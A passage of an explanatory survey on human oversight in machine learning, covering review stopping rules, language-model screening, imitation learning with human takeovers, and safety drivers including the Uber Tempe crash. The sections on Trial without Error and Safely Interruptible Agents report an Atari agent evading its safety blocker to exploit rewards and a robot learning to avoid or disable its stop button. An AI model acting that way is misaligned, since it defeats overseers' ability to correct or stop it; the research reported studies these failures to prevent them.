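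Supporters of random training had objected that a chosen sample is unrepresentative and might teach the model to ignore whole categories of relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman replied that random samples can miss such categories too. In a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1 per cent of each relevant, a random sample of 1,100 documents would include about ten relevant emails but quite possibly no relevant spreadsheets. The model might then learn that spreadsheets are never relevant.

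That answers the objection as far as finding relevant documents goes, but it doesn't help estimate how many are left. If half of the first 1,000 documents the program selects are relevant, we still know almost nothing about the other 700,000. Estimating how many of those are relevant requires a random sample, just as the bank needs random audits of the cheques its reader accepted.

### Medical reviews and ASReview

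Medical reviewers usually aim to find at least 95 per cent of the relevant records. ASReview, a free program from Utrecht University, by default shows the record most likely to be relevant first. In 2021 its developers tested it on four finished reviews, using the original reviewers' decisions as labels. The reviews covered viruses in livestock, software faults, post-traumatic stress and a class of blood-pressure drugs. Each had 2,481 to 8,911 records, of which 38 to 120 were relevant. The developers ran the program 15 times on each review, starting each run with one relevant and one irrelevant record.

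A researcher using ASReview would have found 95 per cent of the relevant studies after reading between 8 and 33 per cent of the records, an average saving of 83 per cent. But finding the last few studies sometimes took much more reading. In one review, the saving fell to about 38 per cent if the researcher had to find every relevant study.

Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, ran 35,000 simulations with ASReview on five reviews and found an even wider spread. In a review with ten relevant studies among 4,878, finding them all required reading 2.9 per cent of the records on average. In another, with 74 among 975, it required reading 76.9 per cent on average and 94.5 per cent in the worst run. They suggest that the method suits narrow questions because the relevant studies then resemble one another.

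*APOE genotype and the effect of statins on lipid outcomes*, a review of how a gene affects response to cholesterol drugs, had a weaker result. People had selected 242 of 4,352 records based on their titles and abstracts, and ASReview's top 242 included only 71 of them. That is about five times as many as chance would give, but a reviewer who stopped there would have missed the other 171.

### Knowing when to stop

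A researcher running a simulation knows when the last relevant study has been found, but nobody knows this in a live review, and people are poor at judging it. Cormack and Grossman (2015) describe an experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents. They had found about 20 per cent on average.

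Many reviewers stop screening after a long run of irrelevant records. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) simulated this rule on 21 sets of records. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41 per cent of the reading on average, but recall fell below 95 per cent in 39 per cent of cases. Requiring a longer run doesn't solve the problem, because the right length differs so much between reviews. Kempny and colleagues found that the longest gap between two relevant studies averaged 2 per cent of the records in one review and 31 per cent in another.

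In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) give a rule for when to stop a review. Before the review starts, someone labels randomly drawn documents until they have found 14 relevant ones, and keeps the list from the people doing the main review. The review then runs as usual and ends when it has found all 14. They prove that, with 95 per cent confidence, the review has by then found at least 80 per cent of the relevant documents.

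If the review ran to the end, it would find all the relevant documents in some order. It stops too early only if all 14 sampled documents fall in the first 80 per cent of that order. Each has a 0.8 chance of doing so, so the chance for all of them is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 per cent. With 13 documents it would be 5.5 per cent, which is too high. The guarantee holds even if the program ranks documents badly, though the review then takes longer. It does require correct labels in the sample.

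Labelling the sample can take almost as much work as the search itself. In the legal search where only 0.25 per cent of documents were relevant, finding 14 of them at random would take about 5,500 labels, while continuous active learning needed 6,000 to reach 75 per cent recall. For a 95 per cent target, the same calculation requires a sample with 59 relevant documents, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Two of the four reviews in the 2021 ASReview test had fewer than 59 relevant studies in total.

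A sample of 14 is also risky because one hard-to-find document can hold up the whole review. In one of Lewis and colleagues' tests on news articles, the most expensive of 100 runs cost 14 times as much with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30. With 30 sampled documents, the review may stop after finding 28 of them, and with 50, it may stop after finding 45. Stopping at 40 of the 50 would look like 80 per cent recall, but true recall would be below 80 per cent more than half the time.

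In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method, reviewers instead sample at the end, reading unread records at random until they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that too many relevant ones remain. In the simulations this missed the recall target in about 3 per cent of cases, but it saved only 15 per cent of the reading. In one computer-science review, the program had found 45 of the 47 relevant papers with 5,029 records unread. To rule out three or more relevant papers among those, reviewers would have to read about 3,200 of them at random and find none relevant. The proof behind this rule is also less complete, because it doesn't formally account for running the test repeatedly.

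Practice is looser than either rule. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks from artificial intelligence, used ASReview with stopping conditions that included reading more than 10 per cent of the records and at least twice the estimated number of relevant ones. These conditions are sensible but don't guarantee any particular recall. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 reviews that had excluded records automatically, and 57 of them named no stopping rule. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) found that the Cochrane handbook, a standard guide for medical reviews, did not recommend stopping early at the time. Reviewers who follow the handbook read every record, but they can still use the ranking to reach the important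 studies sooner.

### Language models that screen without training labels

A language model can screen abstracts using a written description of what counts as relevant, so it needs few labels or none. Medical studies report its sensitivity (another word for recall) and its specificity (the share of irrelevant records it correctly rejects).

Results vary widely. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews, using five studies from each to refine the instructions. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90 per cent of the relevant studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 kept between 77 and 89 per cent. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* was a harder test, with 515 prompts and four reviews published after the models' training data ended. On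 average, the models kept 83.6 per cent of the relevant papers (sensitivity) and excluded 36.6 per cent of the irrelevant ones (specificity).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 abstracts are relevant. At those averages, the model would pass 84 relevant abstracts and about 6,300 irrelevant ones to people, and would discard 16 relevant studies before anyone read them. At a specificity of 84 per cent, people would have to read about 1,600 irrelevant abstracts. Most reviewers would rather do the extra reading than lose relevant studies. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, GPT-4o, instructed to keep uncertain cases, kept all 13 studies that the human reviewers finally chose, plus 96 that it should have rejected.

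Most of these models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* found that newer models could screen accurately even when given many abstracts in one request. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fewer relevant records, while GPT-5 rejected more of the irrelevant ones.

Human labels can still improve a model. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a review for which people had rated more than 8,500 abstracts. The model's score on a measure that combines precision (the share of selected records that are relevant) with recall rose by 81 per cent. But a team that has rated 8,500 abstracts has done much of the work it hoped to avoid, so the gain matters mainly for very large reviews or later updates.

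*Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure* describes a real review in which people still did much of the work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet discarded papers with clearly unrelated titles and sorted the remaining abstracts into five levels of relevance. A person checked the titles in the second- and third-lowest levels and read the abstracts in the top two. Two people then read the full papers independently, and a third helped settle their disagreements.

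In legal work, the saving in labels may be smaller than it looks. The law firm Redgrave compared a language-model tool called aiR with an older active-learning tool on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation, and reported 88 per cent recall for aiR and 64 per cent for the older tool. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that junior lawyers had checked the older tool's selections and rejected many, while aiR's selections counted without a check. When the junior lawyers had the final say in both cases, recall was 64 per cent for the older tool and about 60 per cent for aiR.

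Cormack and Grossman also trained a classifier of their own design on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels, and it did about as well as aiR. On the evidence of this single case, using the language model saved 2,000 training labels, but people still had to write its instructions, and an expert still had to label 1,000 documents to measure its recall. Only 73 of those documents were relevant, so aiR's true recall could be anywhere from 78 to 94 per cent.

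Even that range is based on treating the expert's judgement as correct. The junior lawyers had rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 per cent of those that the junior lawyers had accepted. Experts aren't always consistent either. In an earlier study that Cormack and Grossman cite, one archivist judged the same records twice. Of the records the archivist selected at least once for one category, only 60 per cent were selected both times.

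## Robots that learn when a person takes over

A robot's mistakes change the situations it faces next, whereas a lawyer who mislabels an email doesn't change the other emails. A self-driving car that steers slightly too far left has to choose its next action from that new position, with a slightly different view of the road.

The simplest way to train a robot is to have it copy a person, which researchers call behavioural cloning. Someone drives the car or moves the robot's arm while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. The readings serve as training examples and the actions as their labels. Training on this data produces a policy, the rule the robot uses to pick its next action.

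Good drivers stay in their lane, so recordings of their driving rarely show how to get back from the verge. A small error can take a car trained on these recordings into a situation that no demonstration covered, where a larger error is more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that copied it often got stuck when Mario was right up against one. Extra demonstrations didn't help, because they only showed more early jumps.

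### How errors grow with the length of a task

Suppose a policy picks the wrong action in 1 per cent of the situations that the expert meets, and the task takes 100 steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, as with cheques, we would expect one mistake per run. But if the policy gets every step wrong after its first mistake, the chance that it gets step k wrong is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Adding this up over 100 steps gives about 37 expected mistakes. Over 200 steps it gives about 114, so doubling the length of the task roughly triples the number of mistakes.

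Ross and colleagues give a general limit for policies that copy. If each step costs at most 1, the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

T²ε,

where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate in the situations that the expert meets. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 100² × 0.01 = 100. Since a run of 100 steps can't cost more than 100, the limit rules out nothing. It is a worst case, but there are known examples in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

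The limit is better for a policy with an error rate of 1 per cent in the situations that it reaches itself. The extra cost is then at most

uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put things right at once, u is 1 and the limit is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If recovery costs the equivalent of five bad steps, the limit is 5. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, as when a car goes off a cliff, u can be as high as 100 and the limit is 100 again. Training on the robot's own situations therefore promises most in tasks where an expert could recover from a mistake.

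### DAgger

Getting a low error rate in those situations requires someone to label them. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects these labels in rounds.

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the program records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
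4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, and the developers keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

As in active learning, the state of the model determines which examples people label. DAgger finds the useful examples by running the policy and letting its mistakes lead to them, rather than by measuring uncertainty.

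Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct joystick positions, about 1,000 per lap. The policy that only copied the person's driving fell off as often after 20 laps of data as it had near the start, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

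The mathematical guarantee is narrower than this result may suggest. It requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to the length of the task. It also assumes that the training problem is strongly convex, which roughly means that it has a single best solution and training can reach it from any starting point. That is true for the kart's simple linear controller, but generally not for the neural networks in modern robots.

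### HG-DAgger and the test car

Step 3 is awkward in a real car. The person turns the steering wheel to show what they would do, but a half-trained policy is driving the car, and people steer badly when they can't feel the effect. DAgger has an option to carry out the expert's action instead of the policy's with some probability at each time step. To the driver, this feels like a wheel that responds late, and they may overcorrect.

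In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the person decides when to take over ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). The policy drives until the person sees it getting into danger. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and hands control back. The program records only the person's driving during these recoveries and adds it to the training data for the next policy. Each takeover therefore protects the car and supplies labels for dangerous situations that ordinary demonstrations leave out.

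Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger by having a car weave between parked cars on a two-lane road without leaving it. They began with a policy trained on 10,000 recorded actions and improved it over five rounds, each adding about 2,000 more. HG-DAgger collected fewer in the last round because the expert didn't have to take over as much. They ran the experiment in simulation and in a real car with simulated obstacles. In the real car, the expert turned the wheel to take over and pressed a button to hand back control, while a separate safety driver watched the road.

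In the real car, over five arrangements of obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the policy that only copied had one collision and left the road six times. The rates that Kelly and colleagues report imply that the DAgger and copying policies each drove about a kilometre. The difference between one collision and none over that distance could easily be luck, and they warn against reading much into the numbers. In the simulations, which had more data, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily.

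Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate when the policy was in danger. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and their disagreement served as a measure of its uncertainty, much as in query by committee. The program recorded this measure whenever the person took over, and averaged the last quarter of the readings to set a danger threshold. In simulation, runs that started above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that started below it. Developers could use such a threshold to decide when a finished policy should hand over to a more cautious controller, although Kelly and colleagues left that for later work.

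The method depends on a person who can recognise danger and react in time. Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people can't do that.

### Practice with corrections

A robot whose policy is trained only on human actions has no way to discover a faster or more reliable method. With reinforcement learning, it can find one by trying actions and getting a reward when it succeeds. But a robot that starts with no training may never succeed, and so never get a reward to learn from.

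*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in a system called HIL-SERL. An operator first moves the arm by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These examples train a classifier that recognises when the task is done and supplies the reward. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practises while the operator watches, ready to take control of the arm with a handheld device like a computer mouse.

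The program keeps two collections of data, one for demonstrations and one for practice. It stores the operator's corrections in both but the robot's own actions only in the second. Each training batch takes half its data from each collection. Because the demonstration collection is much smaller, the program uses each human action far more often than each of the robot's.

From this data the program learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

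r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there. The number γ is slightly below 1, so a later reward counts for less. If γ is 0.99, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.61 now and a success 100 steps away is worth 0.37. The robot therefore has a reason to be quick, even if its teacher was slow.

Luo and colleagues tested each finished HIL-SERL policy 100 times on tasks such as inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms, and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Every policy succeeded every time. Policies trained with HG-DAgger, using as many practice runs and about as many corrections, succeeded 29 per cent of the time with the memory card, 41 per cent with the dashboard and 2 per cent with the belt. Across all the tasks, policies trained by imitation succeeded 49.7 per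 cent of the time on average. Two tasks, including whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, were too fast to correct by hand, so the imitation policies for those were trained by plain copying. The HIL-SERL policies were also quicker, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for imitation.

Training took between one and two and a half hours for most tasks and six hours for the timing belt. The operator had to watch throughout, but the hands-on time was much shorter. The operator made long corrections at first, brief ones later, and none by the end.

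Luo and colleagues also trained the robot without corrections, giving it 200 demonstrations instead. Success with the memory card fell to 48 per cent, and with the dashboard panel to zero. In a third task, flipping an object in a pan, the robot still succeeded every time. Corrections seem to matter most where the robot has to keep adjusting to what it touches. With no demonstrations and no corrections, it failed all three tasks every time.

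Luo and colleagues got these results in favourable conditions. In several tasks the robot started with the part already in its grip, and they did not test the policies in cluttered or changing surroundings. A hundred successes in a row are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Each new task required training from scratch, again with a person present.

### Espresso, boxes and laundry

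The company Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a much larger model that could already do many tasks. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) began with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, that they had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then let it practise particular jobs while people recorded whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes took over to correct the model.

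A second model estimates how many steps remain until the job is done. Suppose it estimates 500 steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 430. The robot is 20 steps further ahead than the first estimate implied, so the actions in between were better than usual. If the later estimate is 480, the robot is 30 steps behind. The training program uses this difference to mark each action as positive or negative, then trains the policy on all the actions, with the mark as part of the input. In use, the policy is always given the "positive" mark, so it produces the better kind of action. Amin and colleagues always mark human corrections as positive, which assumes that the person made the right move.

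Practice more than doubled the number of espressos the robot made per hour and roughly halved its failures. The gains were similar for folding varied laundry, the only job on which the final success rate stayed below 90 per cent. In one session the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

| Task | System | Supervised practice | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | HIL-SERL | 1.5 hours | 100% |
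| Fitting a dashboard panel | HIL-SERL | 2 hours | 100% |
| Threading a timing belt | HIL-SERL | 6 hours | 100% |
| Making a double espresso | π∗0.6 | 429 attempts with corrections, 414 without | Over 90% |
| Folding and labelling boxes | π∗0.6 | 720 attempts with corrections, 1,200 without | About 90% |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | π∗0.6 | 600 attempts, none with corrections | Over 90% |

Amin and colleagues report the number of corrected attempts but not how long they took. If each attempt lasted as long as the time limit in the tests, people supervised about 24 hours of espresso making and 120 hours of box assembly. That is far more than for HIL-SERL, although the jobs are longer and less uniform.

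It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the corrections, because Amin and colleagues did not repeat the espresso or box training without them. After practising without corrections, the robot folded 50 per cent more T-shirts and shorts per hour. By then it was nearly as fast as the people who had demonstrated the task, and they found it hard to correct. In another test, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The appendix lists 658 correction attempts for this test, although Amin and colleagues present it as learning without human corrections. The earlier result with T-shirts and shorts is therefore better evidence that the robot can improve without them.

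They think of corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. Taking over is disruptive, and even experts do it inconsistently, so corrections do little for finer qualities such as speed. People were also still needed to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and to set up the next one.

Research in 2026 has mostly tried to help robots learn more from each correction or need fewer corrections. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the actions people choose to shape the robot's estimates of which nearby actions are good, and tests this on five tasks with 20 demonstrations each. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) argues that systems built on HIL-SERL make the robot learn a whole task by trial and error when the task could be split into stages. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes furthest in replacing the operator. A second program learns when to step in, what correction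 to make and when to give control back, and a person remains only as a backup.

### Turning an overseer into training data

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had tried to automate the overseer nine years earlier, in *Trial without Error* (2017). They wanted a program to learn by trial and error without ever making a disastrous error, even at the start. They used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe in each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

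Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the program was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the move, a safe one replaced it, and the program received a penalty. Each frame gave a labelled example: the situation, the proposed move and whether the person had blocked it. The researchers used these examples to train a classifier, the "blocker", which then did the person's job for the remaining 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The person was a temporary training source, someone whose judgements train a model that then works without them.

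In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the programs still learned to play well. The Pong blocker even stopped a program that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the blocker cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker had failed. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, which can earn more points than going on to the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program started going to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for the Coyote to kill it. This looked unlike anything in the blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to what it had been with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained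 blocker reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

The blocker was itself trained to copy a person's decisions, and it failed for the usual reason that copying fails. The person had labelled the situations that the program reached as a beginner, but the program later reached others. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the person do further rounds of labelling as the program's behaviour changes, which is close to what DAgger does.

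The blocker also had to keep running. When Saunders and colleagues only penalised catastrophes and didn't block them, the programs kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it stopped experiencing them, and further training made it forget what it had learned until it tried one again. The probability it gave to a catastrophic move sometimes rose from one in a billion to three in ten.

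The method needs little human time only if catastrophes are common during the labelling. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples from it would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a program might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, the estimate is at least a year.

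Every catastrophe in these tests was also one that a person could prevent at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues expected the method to be less useful when the decisive mistake comes long before the damage.

### What an override teaches the robot

Stopping a robot can teach it to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside, which is the more important task. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for fetching to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry. A robot that could disable its stop button might learn to do that instead, because it would then get the full reward.

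Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such a learner has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions. Whether a learning algorithm has this property can depend on a small detail of how it estimates future reward.

Suppose the robot can either sort one box for a reward of 0.6, or go outside for no reward and then carry in a box for a reward of 1. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The Q-learning algorithm values a move by the best action available afterwards. The best action outside is to carry in the box, so going outside is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the robot goes. Sarsa, another algorithm, values a move by the action that actually followed. Half the time the robot was shut down outside and earned nothing, so going outside is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the robot stays in.

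Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also found a simple fix for Sarsa. When someone interrupts the robot, the program updates its estimate using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one it was forced to take.

The result holds only if the program records the interruption as a different action by the robot, such as "shut down". If it recorded "carry box" with a reward of zero, even Q-learning would estimate that carrying a box earns a reward only half the time.

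The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that never stops trying every action in each. Real robots meet none of these conditions exactly. A robot that always obeyed the stop button might never find out what happens past the point where people stop it, so in the proof the robot ignores the button some of the time, less and less often as it learns. One schedule that satisfies the proof gives the button a 1 − 1/ln t chance of working at step t. After a million steps the robot would still ignore about 7 per cent of presses, although the person could press again at the next step. Under other schedules the chance rises faster, but it still only approaches 1 without reaching it.

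Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised learner that can cope with any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They left open whether it holds for methods that adjust the policy directly, including the one Saunders and colleagues used for Pong and Road Runner.

HIL-SERL estimates future reward from the action its own policy would choose next, as the repaired version of Sarsa does, so a takeover by itself shouldn't count as lost reward. The proof doesn't cover HIL-SERL, which uses a neural network to make its estimates and can face infinitely many situations. Luo and colleagues warn of the opposite bias. If the operator repeatedly takes over for long stretches and finishes the task, the program overestimates future reward, and training can become unstable. They advise making short, specific corrections and then letting the robot continue by itself.

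Other designs deliberately penalise the learner when a person overrides it. Saunders and colleagues penalised every blocked move, and a later method called RLIF, as *UniIntervene++* describes it, treats the start of each human intervention as a negative reward. This signal is sensible if people step in only when the robot is doing badly and the robot can avoid interventions only by doing better. In Road Runner, the program could also avoid being blocked by dying in a corner where the blocker didn't recognise the danger.

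## Safety drivers and human override in self-driving cars

A safety driver is there to protect everybody in and around a self-driving car while its software is still unreliable. The car steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself unless the safety driver overrides it, which in Baum and Laux's terms puts this person on the loop. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, the safety driver watched the road while another person took over to teach the policy.

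Uber's self-driving division required its safety drivers to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

### Who must be ready to take over

Engineers describe self-driving systems by the levels defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE.

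| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives by itself in certain conditions and can stop safely if something fails | Nothing, in those conditions |
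| 5 | Drives by itself everywhere | Nothing |

A Level 3 driver may look away from the road but must respond to an alert. A Level 2 driver has the much harder task of noticing a failure without an alert.

The automation levels describe the intended product, so they can mislead when applied to a prototype. Uber was aiming for Level 4 on mapped routes, but its unfinished software needed a person to watch the road as closely as the driver of a Level 2 car must.

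### How a takeover becomes data

An Uber safety driver could take control by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. A tablet then displayed two icons for ten seconds. The driver pressed "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" if the car had just behaved oddly. Drivers could also tag events such as a stopped school bus. The car recorded its surroundings continually, and engineers used the tags to find the few seconds worth studying.

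Engineers can replay those seconds through a newer version of the software to see whether it would do better. If the old version failed to recognise an object, people can label the object and add it to the training data, much as HG-DAgger adds a person's recoveries. If the fault is in a hand-written rule, retraining won't help and an engineer has to change the rule.

A replay is only reliable until the new software acts differently from the old. If the new software brakes two seconds earlier, a pedestrian might stop or hurry, and the recording can't show which. After that point, engineers have to simulate the scene and guess how people would move.

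### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvos hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at a point without a crosswalk. The car was driving itself around an 11.2-mile test loop at about 45 mph.

Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The software then repeatedly changed how it classified her.

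| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane and stationary, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
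| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. For instance, a vehicle in a lane would probably continue along that lane. But whenever the class changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions, so at first it had only one position, which is not enough to calculate a speed.

Suppose Herzberg was walking at 1.5 metres per second. She entered the lane next to the car's lane 3.9 seconds before the impact, so she would walk another 5.9 metres before the car arrived. That would take her across the 4.1-metre-wide lane and into the car's path. Software can easily calculate this if it stores her position from a second earlier.

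The software also did not account for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Uber's driver training, by contrast, covered jaywalkers and used motorised dummies to imitate pedestrians.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

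After the delay, the software could brake at up to 7 m/s², increasing the braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, but only if this would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, so the worst emergencies got the least braking. Removing the delay alone would not have saved Herzberg, because at that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum and had only 1.2.

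Uber had arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to be switched off in self-driving mode. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

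In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time to avoid her. This is weak evidence that the software had improved in general, because Uber could learn from this crash when changing it. It does show that engineers could fix the fault.

### What the safety driver was doing

A camera inside the car recorded the safety driver, whom the NTSB calls the operator. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car travels more than half a kilometre in that time. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

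She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no activity. Her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Uber used to send two employees in each car, a driver to watch the road and a second person in the passenger seat to note unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, it gave both jobs to the driver. Uber said that a new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. But the only person watching the road now sometimes had to look away to take notes, and no colleague was there to object if the driver watched a television show.

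Uber's supervisors could watch the camera footage but rarely did, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's footage. She had never received a reprimand, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months before. From the few videos it checked between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, other operators were probably breaking it too.

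The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively, and doing too little to counter their growing complacency. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement.

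### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it is hard for people to supervise automatic systems. Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the jobs they couldn't automate, including watching the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even a motivated person can't keep watching something on which little happens for more than about half an hour, but Uber required its safety drivers to take a break only after 4.5 hours.

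Bainbridge also argued that people lose skills they don't use. An operator who seldom controls the machine by hand still has to take over in the situations the automation can't handle. Operators therefore need more training as failures become rarer.

Later experiments measured automation complacency, the drop in attention when people monitor a system that is usually right. NTSB investigators cite studies of air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and a general finding that people miss more failures when failures are rare. A car that swerves every ten minutes keeps its driver alert, but the operator in Tempe had finished the same loop 73 times in self-driving mode.

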